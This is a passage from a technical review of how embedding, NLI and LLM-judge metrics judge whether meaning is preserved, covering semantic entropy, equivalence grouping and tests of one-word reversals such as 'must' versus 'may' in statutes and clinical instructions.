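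addition: 4 / (4 + 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.45

Here the output is the subject, so the model gives more weight to its extra claims, as a developer checking summaries would want. But if the question is how similar the source is to the output, the two figures are swapped, even though the second output still contains six invented claims. Some uses also require the opposite weights. In a copy of a surgical checklist, for example, a missing step may be worse than an extra one, whichever text people focus on.

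Salience can also make similarity ratings asymmetric when two texts contain the same amount of information. Suppose the source gives a dose of 5 mg and the output changes it to 50 mg. Each text makes one claim that the other lacks. If the larger dose is more striking, the contrast model predicts different ratings in the two directions, even though neither text entails the other.

The asymmetries also differ in size. The reliable gaps in ratings of countries and figures were about 2 to 3% of the scale, whereas swapping the texts in the example lowers precision from 1.0 to 0.4. Developers have good reason to use a directional score for summaries, and that reason doesn't depend on Tversky's experiments.

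### Two-way entailment given a question

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses two-way entailment to test automatically whether two of a model's answers to a question are equivalent. The software attaches the question to both answers and gives the pair to an NLI model, once in each order. It counts the answers as equivalent only if the NLI model returns "entailment" both times. The question is needed because a short answer may not be a statement on its own. "Paris" alone entails nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris."

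This test is symmetric, like cosine similarity, but its result depends on the question being answered. "Yes, on Friday" and "Yes, on Monday" are equivalent if someone asked whether the parcel would arrive, but not if they asked when.

Some researchers keep the result graded. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) estimates the probability that two annotations are equivalent as the geometric mean of the two entailment probabilities:

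P(a equivalent to b) = √[P(a entails b) × P(b entails a)]

If the probability is 0.95 in one direction and 0.05 in the other, the estimate is 0.22, compared with 0.50 for an ordinary average. One low probability is enough to bring the estimate down, which suits a test of equivalence. But the estimate is the same whether the output omitted something or added it, so it can't distinguish the two cases in the ten-claim example.

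### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues used semantic entropy to measure how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Some researchers compute it by grouping answers by cosine similarity, but Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as a match only if each entails the other. The software usually samples about ten answers. It compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none match.

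In one of their examples, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the two Paris answers gives 0.33, which better reflects how sure the model is. When a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, researchers can use each group's share of the sampled answers instead.

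*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used the measure to find confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib might give the correct answer, KRAS G12C, one time and KRAS G12D another. The two answers differ by one letter, so counting shared characters would make them look almost identical.

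Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for ranking wrong answers above right ones, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the exact wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. High semantic entropy is a sign that an answer may be wrong, but wrong answers can also have low semantic entropy. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero.

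### Errors in the grouping

Suppose ten answers to a question fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The entropy, using each group's share of the answers, is

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.90 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If the software wrongly merges the two smaller groups, the entropy falls to 0.67 nats. If it wrongly splits the group of 6 into two groups of 3, the entropy rises to 1.31 nats. *Anchor and Check* (2026) notes that one wrong merge can change the sizes of several groups among ten answers.

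Sampling introduces another error. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, by McCabe and colleagues, shows that entropy estimated from ten answers is usually too low, because the sample may miss rare meanings. They add that wrongly splitting answers that share a meaning raises the estimate, so the total error could go in either direction.

Kuhn and colleagues checked their classifier against 300 hand-labelled answers for each of two datasets, and it was right 92.7% of the time on one and about 95% on the other. When they raised the randomness of sampling, many answers became nonsensical combinations of words, and accuracy fell to 61% in a sample of 100. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an accuracy of about 94% for language models that group short factual answers. Most of the errors were wordy refusals put in separate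 groups, rather than different answers put in the same group. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so a classifier that judged 95% of pairs correctly would still get about two wrong.

Because of errors, the judgments are also not always transitive. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021) tested whether NLI models could combine two inferences. For example, "Jo knows that Sam bought a red car" entails "Sam bought a red car", which entails "Sam bought a car". Models that handled each kind of step with over 80% accuracy did not reliably chain them. They seemed to judge the combined inference by how much it resembled examples of the first step in their training data. These models are now old, but Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own method. Their groups can depend on the order in which the software compares the answers. They found that this caused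 no noticeable problem because most cases were clear.

Farquhar and colleagues also used a looser test on biographies, where the NLI model missed some genuine matches. Two answers counted as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This relation is symmetric but not transitive, even if the classifier makes no mistakes. Take the answers "1998", "1 October 1998" and "5 May 1998":

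- If "1998" comes first, both full dates entail it and join its group. There is one group, and the entropy is 0.
- If "1 October 1998" comes first and "5 May 1998" second, they contradict each other and start separate groups. "1998" then joins the first of these, and the entropy is 0.64.

The strict test avoids this problem but can separate answers that differ only in how specific they are. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave only the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The strict test separated them, so the measure wrongly flagged a confabulation. The researchers say the exact day was probably irrelevant in that context, although it would matter in others.

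Other papers form groups differently. *VISTA* (2026), a method for auditing models that interpret images, tests every pair of answers and links those that entail each other. Any answers joined by a chain of links form a group. The order of the answers no longer matters, but one false link can merge two large groups. In the 6, 3, 1 example, merging the groups of 6 and 3 lowers the entropy from 0.90 to 0.33. *HEDGE* (2025) also merges answers in chains, but adds a filter that keeps contradictory answers apart. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) lets a claim join a group if it matches any one member, then breaks up the larger groups.

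Liu treats each judgment of equivalence as a biased coin toss and looks for groups whose members match each other more often than they match outsiders. There are 18 pairs between a group of 6 and a group of 3, so one false match would have little effect. Liu proves that, under certain conditions, errors in the grouping affect the entropy less and less as the number of texts grows. The proof assumes that equivalent texts are more likely to match than non-equivalent ones. It doesn't cover a classifier that always mistakes "withhold" for "administer", because that mistake doesn't average out over more texts.

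### Comparisons with human groupings

If equivalence is the relation that matters, sorting answers by two-way entailment should give better groups than sorting them by embeddings. McCabe and colleagues tested this on 131 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning. The table shows how often each method agreed with that person on whether a pair of answers belonged together.

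| Method | Questions whose answers had several meanings | Questions whose answers had one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, judged by a language model | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Two-way entailment, judged by an NLI model | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Embeddings, neighbours at a cosine of 0.95 or more | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings, neighbours at 0.90 or more | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, neighbours at 0.85 or more | 0.66 | 0.76 |

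Embeddings perform nearly as well as entailment when the threshold is strict, but much worse when it is loose. A developer without human labels would not know which threshold to choose. The task also suits embeddings fairly well, because the answers are short and often name different things. It doesn't test whether embeddings can distinguish an instruction from its reversal. With only one annotator, small differences in the table may not mean much.

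*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) compared how language models and two experts scored 100 lists of five answers. Each score was based on how the answers in a list grouped by meaning. The experts initially disagreed on some lists and settled on a score by discussion. The models' score matched the experts' agreed score exactly for 66% of the lists and was within one point for 91%.

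Such disagreements do not always mean that someone is wrong. *Calibrated?* (2026), which groups answers to medical questions, calls the task "inherently underdetermined" because different groupings can be valid at different levels of abstraction. For example, two answers that recommend different drugs of the same class belong together when grouped by class, but not when grouped by drug.

Researchers usually settle the matter with an instruction that fits their purpose:

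| Work | What its test of equivalence ignores |
|---|---|
| *VISTA* | Differences in wording or level of detail |
| *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* | Expressions of doubt, such as "I guess" |
| *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* | The reasoning that led to the final answer |

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) groups "I guess Paris is the capital of France" with "Paris is the capital city of France". This makes sense for finding out which answer a model favours, but it would be a mistake when checking a summary of a drug's side effects, where "might cause seizures" and "causes seizures" are different warnings. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) compares only final answers in mathematics and multiple-choice tasks, so two answers with incompatible reasoning can still count as equivalent. Premise 3 is partly right, because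 human and automated judgments of equivalence both depend on first specifying in what respect two texts must match, as Goodman said of similarity. Once that respect is specified, equivalence is still symmetric.

### Factual equivalence

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that similarity and strict two-way entailment are the wrong relations for comparing a model's answers. They propose factual equivalence, which holds when two answers give the same fact in reply to the question, however much else they mention. To show the difference, they compared up to 1,000 pairs of answers of each kind and averaged the scores.

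| Example of a pair | Same fact? | Ordinary sentence embeddings | NLI model | Embeddings trained for factual equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences crediting *The Origin of Species* to Charles Darwin and to Alfred Wallace | No | 0.91 | Not given | 0.45 |
| "Charles Darwin." and a sentence that also gives the year 1859 | Yes | Not given | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." and "Paris" | Yes | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

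Ordinary embeddings score two contradictory sentences higher, on average, than a correct sentence paired with a correct one-word answer. The averages are 0.91 and 0.36, so a threshold low enough to accept a typical match would also accept a typical contradiction.

The NLI model fails for a different reason, which is partly built into strict entailment. "Charles Darwin." doesn't entail that he published the book in 1859, so a low score in that direction is correct. But the score of 0.29 averages both directions, and it would have been at least 0.5 if the model had given full marks to the longer answer entailing the shorter one. The model must therefore have scored that direction too low.

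Hoche and colleagues trained an embedding model to recognize factual equivalence. They collected a language model's answers to 1,720 questions and had another model mark them as correct or incorrect. They then trained the embedding model to place correct answers to the same question close together and incorrect ones farther away. Each embedding represents the question and the answer together. When they used the new embeddings in existing methods for detecting wrong answers, the average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73, and the highest average for any method rose from 0.68 to 0.76. Results improved in 120 of 126 comparisons.

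The new score is still a symmetric cosine, so the improvement did not come from adding the direction of entailment. Including the question helped only a little, raising the result from 0.742 to 0.759 in otherwise identical models. The wrong answers used in training mattered more. When Hoche and colleagues replaced them with answers to unrelated questions, the result fell to 0.705. Wrong answers to the same question share its topic and much of its wording, so the model had to learn which part of the sentence carried the fact.

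The comparison may exaggerate the weakness of two-way entailment. Hoche and colleagues tested it with an NLI model, but Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5, a general language model, to judge entailment between full-sentence answers. Farquhar and colleagues also asked for one brief sentence, whereas Hoche and colleagues set no length limit, so their answers could differ more in irrelevant detail. These choices, along with different models and questions, may explain why semantic entropy scored 0.61 in this comparison and 0.79 in the earlier experiments.

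Factual equivalence also has a narrower use than its name suggests. The training treats all correct answers to a question as equivalent, which works for the capital of France but not for "Name a continent on Earth", where "Africa" and "Asia" are both correct. The relation also ignores everything except the answer to one question, so it is too lenient for checking whether a text keeps its meaning. If the question is who wrote the book, a sentence that correctly names Darwin but dates the book to 1959 still counts as equivalent. In the ten-claim example, an output could match its source on the fact in question and still contain six invented ones.

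To check a whole text this way, a developer would need a question for every claim the output should keep and every claim it adds. Farquhar and colleagues used a similar method on 21 biographies written by GPT-4. A language model split the biographies into 150 separate claims and wrote questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 then generated new answers to the questions, and the researchers measured whether these agreed with the original claim. The method detected false claims better than asking the model whether they were true. Its main source of error was questions that missed obvious parts of the claim.

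## How scores respond when an edit changes the meaning

Two studies from 2026 tested how similarity scores respond to small edits that change a text's meaning, such as replacing "must" with "may". Both found that embedding scores usually stay high, but their results differ on whether NLI models do better. Researchers have known of this weakness for years. According to Frias, Blagec and colleagues found in 2019 that every embedding model they tried scored negated sentences above genuinely similar ones.

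### One-word edits to Quebec statutes

Researchers commonly check that a metric of meaning preservation gives its highest score to a text paired with itself and its lowest to a text paired with an unrelated one. Baral (2026), in *LEXFLIP*, points out that merely counting shared words passes both checks, because an exact copy shares every word and an unrelated text shares few. To show that a metric responds to meaning, researchers need texts that keep the words but change the meaning.

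Baral made 373 texts by copying French sentences from two Quebec statutes, the Automobile Insurance Act and the Highway Safety Code, and making one small edit to each copy. Some edits replace *doit* (must) with *peut* (may) or the reverse. Others swap the insurer and the insured, change "before" to "after" or "all" to "some", delete a "not", or multiply an amount by ten. A filter removed edits that produced faulty French. The average token Jaccard between original and copy is 0.93, which means that on average 93% of the distinct tokens in the two texts appear in both.

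A metric m then scores each sentence s against itself, against its edited copy s′, and against an unrelated sentence u from the statutes. The margin is calculated from the average scores:

margin = [m(s, s) − m(s, s′)] / [m(s, s) − m(s, u)]

A margin of 0 means the metric scores the edited sentence the same as an exact copy, and a margin of 1 means it scores it the same as an unrelated sentence. BERTScore with a French language model averaged 1.000 for exact copies, 0.982 for edited sentences and 0.193 for unrelated sentences, so its margin is 0.018/0.807, or 0.022. Dividing by each metric's own range allows a fair comparison between metrics that use the whole scale and metrics whose scores are all high.

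| Metric | Exact copy | Edited copy | Unrelated sentence | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way NLI (the lower of the two directions) | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| One-way NLI, output entails source | 0.784 | 0.432 | 0.042 | 0.473 |
| One-way NLI, source entails output | 0.784 | 0.469 | 0.043 | 0.424 |
| LLM judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Token Jaccard | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
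| Cosine of LaBSE embeddings | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| BERTScore, recall only | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.240 | 0.023 |
| BERTScore, F1 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
| Difference in length | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.011 |

The four embedding models and three versions of BERTScore that Baral tested all had margins between 0.022 and 0.039, smaller than the margin for a plain count of shared tokens. They scored the exact copy above the edited one every time, but a similarity gate never has to rank a rewrite against an exact copy.

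Recall-only BERTScore, a directional score, had almost the same margin as F1 from the same language model. But most of the edits replace a word rather than remove one, so they do not test the omissions that recall should detect best.

Checking both directions made a clear difference for NLI. Just over half of the edits (193) swap "must" and "may", which on the usual reading breaks entailment in only one direction. Taking the lower of the two scores catches the edit whichever way the swap goes, which probably explains much of the gap between the two-way margin of 0.670 and the one-way margins.

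Some edits were much harder to detect than others. Averaged over all 13 scorers, the margin was 0.333 for deleting "not", 0.256 for multiplying an amount by ten, 0.153 for changing "all" to "some", and 0.035 for swapping insurer and insured. The last figure comes from just 14 sentences.

### The LLM judge

The LLM judge was a DeepSeek chat model that rated each pair from 1 to 10, deducting a point for every legal error it identified. On average, it gave exact copies 10.00, unrelated sentences 1.06, and edited copies 6.69. A test that accepted ratings of 6 or more would therefore accept the average reversed clause.

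Baral blames the rubric more than the model. Under a rubric that deducts points per error, a complete reversal counts as one error and loses few points. In a comparison of prompts, the margin was 0.42 with the rubric and 0.69 with a bare instruction that left out the list of error types. Repeating the same prompt changed the margin by only 0.002.

The judge also rated the two directions of the same swap differently, giving an average of 4.72 when "must" became "may" and 8.02 when "may" became "must". Baral concludes that the judge was rating how serious the change was, not whether the texts were equivalent. That might be reasonable in some uses, since losing an obligation can be worse than gaining one, but someone whose choice became a duty might disagree. No lawyers rated these pairs, so it is unclear whether people would show the same asymmetry.

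Language models also have trouble with negation when they aren't acting as judges. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent models repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases after a question was negated, for example by answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?"

### Human ratings followed length

Baral also compared the metrics with human ratings from FrJudge, an existing collection of 297 insurance clauses that GPT-4 Turbo had simplified. Five law students had rated how well each simplification kept the legal meaning, on a scale from 1 to 10.

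| Scorer | Correlation with the average human rating | Margin on the edited statutes |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.755 | 0.370 |
| Difference in length | 0.641 | 0.011 |
| Best embedding-based metric (a version of BERTScore) | 0.482 | 0.035 |
| Two-way NLI | 0.395 | 0.670 |
| Token Jaccard | 0.303 | 0.079 |

The change in length predicted the ratings better than any embedding metric or NLI model did. It also beat the typical student, whose ratings correlated at 0.597 with the average of the other four. A developer who chose a metric by its correlation with these ratings would therefore prefer length to NLI, even though length is almost useless for detecting a reversal, because "must" and "may" are about the same length.

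The students' rubric helps explain this. They deducted a point per error, and the most common error was omission, which makes a text shorter. The students also disagreed strongly. Three gave an average rating of 7.61 and the other two an average of 4.34, and for 63% of the clauses the highest and lowest ratings were at least 6 points apart. The result may therefore reflect how this group applied its rubric more than how people judge meaning in general.

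### Separating wording from meaning

A reversal of meaning may change only one word, while a faithful restatement may change nearly all of them, so wording and meaning can push a similarity score in opposite directions. To measure their effects separately, Frias wrote test pairs in a two-by-two design. The table illustrates the design with the instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". The "administer" rewrite is based on one from the audit, and the others are invented.

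| | Shares most words with the source | Shares few words with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | "Withhold the study drug from every participant who reports chest tightness" | "If a patient's chest feels tight, do not give them the trial medicine" |
| Opposite decision | "Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness" | "Patients should get the trial medicine even if their chest feels tight" |

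The full set has 80 pairs. Half test whether two hypotheses are the same, and half test whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Each task uses ten source texts, and each text appears once in each of the four cells. Frias ran seven embedding models on the pairs in nine configurations.

When the decision was held constant, cosine similarity separated pairs that shared many words from pairs that shared few with an AUROC of 0.975–1.000. When lexical overlap was held constant, it separated pairs with the same decision from pairs with opposite decisions with an AUROC of 0.440–0.815. The configuration used in a working agent system scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other, about the same as guessing.

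The AUROC for overlap was near-perfect partly because Frias used pairs that differed greatly in overlap. When the pairs differed less, it fell to 0.62–0.93. The models also varied widely in their scores for decisions. The best two ranked a paraphrase above a complete reversal with the same overlap at an AUROC of 0.79–0.90, so their embeddings clearly contain information about which decision a text expresses.

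### How a test set can produce an AUROC of 0

Suppose a developer writes ten faithful restatements of some instructions and ten reversals, without controlling for word overlap. The restatements use new words and have cosines between 0.60 and 0.80 with their sources, while the reversals change one word and have cosines between 0.85 and 0.97. The reversal scores higher in all 100 pairings of a restatement with a reversal, so the AUROC for recognizing faithful texts is 0.

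Frias reproduced this using only two cells of the design: opposite decisions that shared many words, and matching decisions that shared few. The AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.040 in the rest. In Frias's texts, a natural reversal had a token Jaccard of about 0.72 with its source, and a full restatement had about 0.06.

With overlap held constant, a reversal changed the embedding more than a restatement did in 29 of 36 comparisons. Embeddings therefore do not represent negation backwards, even though the result of 0 is below the 0.5 that a score with no information about meaning would get. Frias admits to briefly believing that reversals always move an embedding less than restatements do, before noticing that the comparison had again mixed up wording and meaning.

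The unbalanced test is still informative about gates because in real rewrites, too, faithful versions often use new words while errors change only one word. It comes closer to measuring what a gate can do with the embeddings, while the balanced test measures what the embeddings contain.

### The guard that never raised an alarm

Frias also audited the agent system's drift guard, which is set to raise an alarm when the cosine is below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of the 56 changes that broke the meaning or the 15 faithful rewrites. The altered instructions had cosines between 0.832 and 0.9997. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a cosine of 0.9608.

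A higher threshold would not have helped much, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, in the middle of the same range. Frias scored thresholds by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad changes caught and the share of faithful rewrites accepted. A guard that approves everything gets 0.5, and the best threshold reached less than 0.58, even when Frias chose it using the test data.

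The guard's score was worst at detecting changes that might look minor but matter in practice. For "must" weakened to "should", the AUROC was 0.000 on the original set of texts and 0.125 on a set written separately. For changed quantities or units, it was 0.160 and 0.067. For negation, it was closer to chance, at 0.433 and 0.442.

Other tools had similar problems on the two-by-two texts. The LlamaIndex grader, at its default threshold, accepted 42.5% to 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding configuration. A filter from LangChain, another framework for building applications on language models, is meant to remove redundant documents, but in 20–90% of cases it removed documents that disagreed with the one it kept. Frias examined the test suites of four such components and found no test in which two texts shared wording but differed in their decision.

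### Repairs that failed on new texts

The best cosine threshold depends on how many words two texts share. It shifted by a median of 0.26 between the high-overlap and low-overlap pairs. An obvious fix is to give the gate both the cosine and the token Jaccard. Frias tried this, along with a better embedding model and an NLI model. In the table, 0.5 is the same as guessing.

| Repair | Original texts | Separately written texts |
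|---|---|---|
| Better embedding model, same kind of gate | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Gate that uses both cosine and token Jaccard | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| NLI model (AUROC) | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Frias had predicted that the gate using token Jaccard would work on the new texts, but it failed because the relation between overlap and faithfulness had changed. Faithful rewrites had a token Jaccard of 0.11–0.50 with their sources in the original set and 0.06–0.79 in the new set. A team that tested the gate only on its own examples would have thought the problem was solved.

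These results come from small sets of texts. The two-by-two design has only ten pairs per cell for each task, and one annotator labelled them. Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end. A language model generated the texts, which were mostly short software or clinical instructions. Even the "separately written" texts came from an isolated session rather than an independent person, so a real change of author could make more difference.

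### Why NLI did well in one study and failed in the other

Two-way NLI had by far the highest margin in Baral's test, but an NLI model did no better than guessing on Frias's new texts. The most likely reason is that Baral compared the altered texts with exact copies, while Frias compared them with faithful rewrites.

Suppose an NLI model gives exact copies 0.78, reversals 0.27 and faithful paraphrases also 0.27. Its margin would be about 0.67, as in Baral's test, but its AUROC for telling paraphrases from reversals would be 0.5, because it would be reacting to any change, whether or not the meaning changed. Two results suggest that NLI models can be this strict. The one Baral used gave exact copies an average of only 0.78, and only 1.3% of them reached 0.99. The one Hoche and colleagues tested also gave low scores to answers that stated the same fact at different levels of detail.

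Baral suggests another explanation, that NLI models do well on these edits because their training data contain many contrasts involving negation, quantities, and words like "all" and "some". This may have raised the margin, but it doesn't explain the disagreement very well, because many of Frias's changes were the same kinds of edit.

The type of text could matter too. Laws mostly state what people must or may do, whereas Frias used commands, which fit entailment less neatly. But the NLI model reached 0.831 on the original set, which also consisted of instructions. That figure is based on only five faithful rewrites, so it may be due to chance. The 0.533 figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.71. The studies also used different NLI models and different languages.

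Adding faithful paraphrases to Baral's set could settle much of this. *Compared to What?* (2026), a work on measuring the effects of prompt edits, describes a suitable control, which calculates the share of tokens an edit changes and then has a language model reword the original to a similar extent without changing its meaning. If NLI scored such paraphrases near 0.78 and reversals near 0.27, it would be a good basis for a gate. Baral acknowledges that this control is missing and recommends it for the next version. Lawyers could also check the labels, since Baral assumed rather than tested that each edit changes the law. Because the edits follow a few templates, a developer could train a metric to spot them without improving it in general.

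### Comparing negation with a harmless insertion

In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) build Concept Separation Curves by inserting "not" at random places in a sentence and, as a control, separately inserting an article such as "a" or "the". Both changes add one word, but only "not" is supposed to change the meaning. They compute the cosine similarity between each altered sentence and the original, then plot the distribution of scores for each type of insertion as a curve. The area the two curves share is 0 if they are completely separate and 1 if they are identical.

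On short Dutch descriptions of job skills, the shared area was 0.02 for GroNLP, a Dutch model, and 0.20 for LaBSE, a multilingual model. It was 0.67 for fastText, an older method. With fastText, adding "not" generally changed the score less than adding an article.

Longer sentences made the curves harder to separate. GroNLP's shared area was 0.09 for short Dutch sentences from the web but 0.29 when longer ones were included. One word is a smaller part of a long text, so its effect is easier to miss. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an extreme example, a long sentence about research grants. Adding "very well" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, but negating one of the two versions raised the cosine to 0.98.

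Some of the results from Keuren and colleagues are doubtful. The curves for MPNET, another embedding model, overlapped almost completely, and some cosines were close to −1 after a single word was added. Cosines that low are very unusual for sentence embeddings and may reflect how the model was run. Random insertions often make sentences ungrammatical, and adding an article can slightly change the meaning. The shared area also doesn't show which change had the greater effect, so it could be near 0 for a model whose cosines fell sharply when an article was added but only slightly when "not" was added.

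### Paraphrases and translations as controls

A harder test checks whether an embedding model scores a sentence as more similar to a paraphrase than to a near-copy with a different meaning. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) made about 13,000 sets of three sentences for this test. To alter a sentence, their software converts it into a graph of who does what to whom, changes the graph, and generates a new sentence from it. "The snake bites the tiger" can become "The tiger bites the snake", which shares more words with the original than the paraphrase "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" does.

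Across 29 embedding models, the near-copy scored at least as high as the paraphrase in 31% of cases when a word was replaced by its opposite, 29% when the sentence was negated, and 21% when two roles were swapped. The result depended heavily on the paraphrases. On a measure that combines AUROC with the share of correct choices, the best model scored 0.95 in a collection where the paraphrases had an average word similarity of 0.9 with the original sentences, and 0.80 in one where the average was 0.4. The collections differ in other ways too, but Frias's account of overlap would predict this drop, which appears here in a far larger set of texts.

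*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) used translations instead of paraphrases. A model should place a foreign sentence closer to its correct English version than to an altered one. The foreign sentence usually shares few words with either version, so word overlap helps little. Embeddings did much better here. For sentences in about 200 languages, LaBSE chose correctly 90% of the time, and the best of the 17 models did so 91% of the time. Most models did better on negation than on swapped roles or opposites. Accuracy fell by about 16% when the altered sentence was part of a paragraph.

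These figures may be somewhat too favourable. The software generates a new English sentence from the altered graph, which can change more than the intended detail or make the sentence awkward. A model might then score the correct version higher for reasons unrelated to the change in meaning.

LaBSE appears in all four of these tests, and its results vary with the control.

| Test | What the altered text is compared with | Result for LaBSE |
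|---|---|---|
| Baral | An exact copy | Margin of 0.039 |
| Keuren and colleagues | The same short Dutch phrase with an added article | Shared area of 0.20 |
| Li and colleagues | A paraphrase with similar wording | Score of 0.97 |
| Li and colleagues | A paraphrase with different wording | Score of 0.54 |
| Michail and colleagues | A translation pair | 90% correct |

The rows use different measures, so only the two from Li and colleagues are directly comparable. Still, they show that a model can rank sentences well with a small margin. LaBSE moves an altered sentence only slightly, which is enough to choose the right translation but less than the effect of a paraphrase's new wording. A gate that has to accept such paraphrases will therefore also accept many altered sentences.

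### Current large embedding models

Larger models have not removed the problem. Michail and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, a recent family built on large language models. Average accuracy over their three datasets rose from 69% for the smallest to 80% for the largest, which has 8 billion parameters. LaBSE reached 88% with at most about a tenth as many parameters.

In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same 8-billion-parameter model and a recent one from Jina on whole documents. They had a language model edit each document to contradict one of its original claims. For example, a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" was changed to say that it "often remains elevated". They then compared how well each version matched a search query.

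| Method | Original scored higher, all edits | Original scored higher, smallest edits |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 69% | 84% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 56% | 58% |
| Jina v5 | 52% | 56% |

The median difference in score between the two versions was only about 0.01 for both embedding models, so a contradiction can change a document's score very little. A result near 50% is not necessarily a mistake, because a query often asks about a subject without favouring either answer, and a search system might reasonably return both documents. Some of the edits were also imperfect. One of the two people who checked a sample of 120 pairs judged that only 58% of the edited documents had stopped supporting the original claim.

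Deng (2026) tests more directly whether two sentences mean the same in *Computation Over Geometry*. The sentences in each pair share most of their words, often in a different order, and Deng matched the paraphrases and non-paraphrases for word overlap. Most of the 19 embedding models had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best reached 0.70. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.61.

Language models that processed both sentences together did much better. A simple classifier that Deng trained on their internal states reached an AUROC of 0.90–0.96 with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. But processing the sentences together was not sufficient. Of six rerankers, the models search systems use to compare a query with each candidate passage, three scored 0.89–0.94 and the other three only 0.55–0.64.

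The embeddings' weakness also depends on the kind of sentence. On pairs of Quora questions with matched overlap, three small embedding models reached 0.81–0.83 without further training. Questions that differ in meaning often also differ in topic, which embeddings can detect, whereas sentences with reordered words usually have the same topic.

Deng then simulated a help system that answers a question by finding the closest entry in a collection of 2,222. When the collection contained both the correct entry and a near-copy with a different meaning, cosine similarity ranked the correct one first only 47% of the time. When only the near-copy was present, the system answered 99% of the time, although it should have declined.

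## Whether symmetry and missing context cause the errors

Premise 4 contains two claims. The first is that embedding scores are systematically wrong about whether meaning is preserved, and the second is that symmetry and missing context cause these errors. Tests with small edits support the first claim. The second is doubtful, because shared wording, the training objective or an uneven spread of embeddings could also cause such errors.

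| Possible cause | Errors to expect | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | An omission and an addition score the same when two texts trade places | A score that distinguishes source from output |
| Missing context | A verdict that suits one use of a text is wrong for another | Stating the purpose |
| Shared wording | Near-copies with a changed meaning score above faithful restatements, in either order and for any purpose | Holding lexical overlap constant |
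| Training objective | Texts on the same subject score high whatever they assert | Training on near-copies that differ in meaning |
| Uneven spread of embeddings | Nearly all pairs score high, including unrelated ones | Removing the directions that dominate the space |

### Reversed instructions

Symmetry can't explain why gates accept reversals. "Withhold the drug" and "administer the drug" contradict each other whichever comes first, so a symmetric metric could correctly give the pair a low score. In Baral's test of edited statutes, a recall-only version of BERTScore did no better than its symmetric version, and checking entailment in both directions, which is symmetric, worked better than checking it in one.

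Missing context explains little here either. Anyone who has to act on the two instructions needs to treat them as different. Someone counting how many instructions mention the drug could treat them as alike, but such uses are rare, so knowing the use would seldom help.

Shared wording fits the errors much better than symmetry or missing context does. Frias measured how far reversals and faithful restatements moved the embeddings of 20 texts in nine configurations. When the restatements used new words, they moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as the reversals did, and they moved it farther in all 180 comparisons. When word overlap was held constant, the reversals usually moved it farther. The score was symmetric and context-free in both cases, so neither property can account for the change.

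Training may help explain why wording carries so much weight. Many search systems only need to find texts with relevant content. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) contrasts these with systems that must accept a text only if it expresses the same proposition. Those systems must detect when an edit attaches a description to the wrong thing, swaps who did what to whom, or changes what a negation applies to. As the paper's title states, training models to detect these differences makes them generalize less well at search. A company that sells one embedding model for every purpose therefore has a reason not to fix this weakness.

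In the experiments by Hoche and colleagues, the choice of training examples also mattered more than whether the embeddings included the question, but the question is only one kind of context.

### Unevenly spread embeddings

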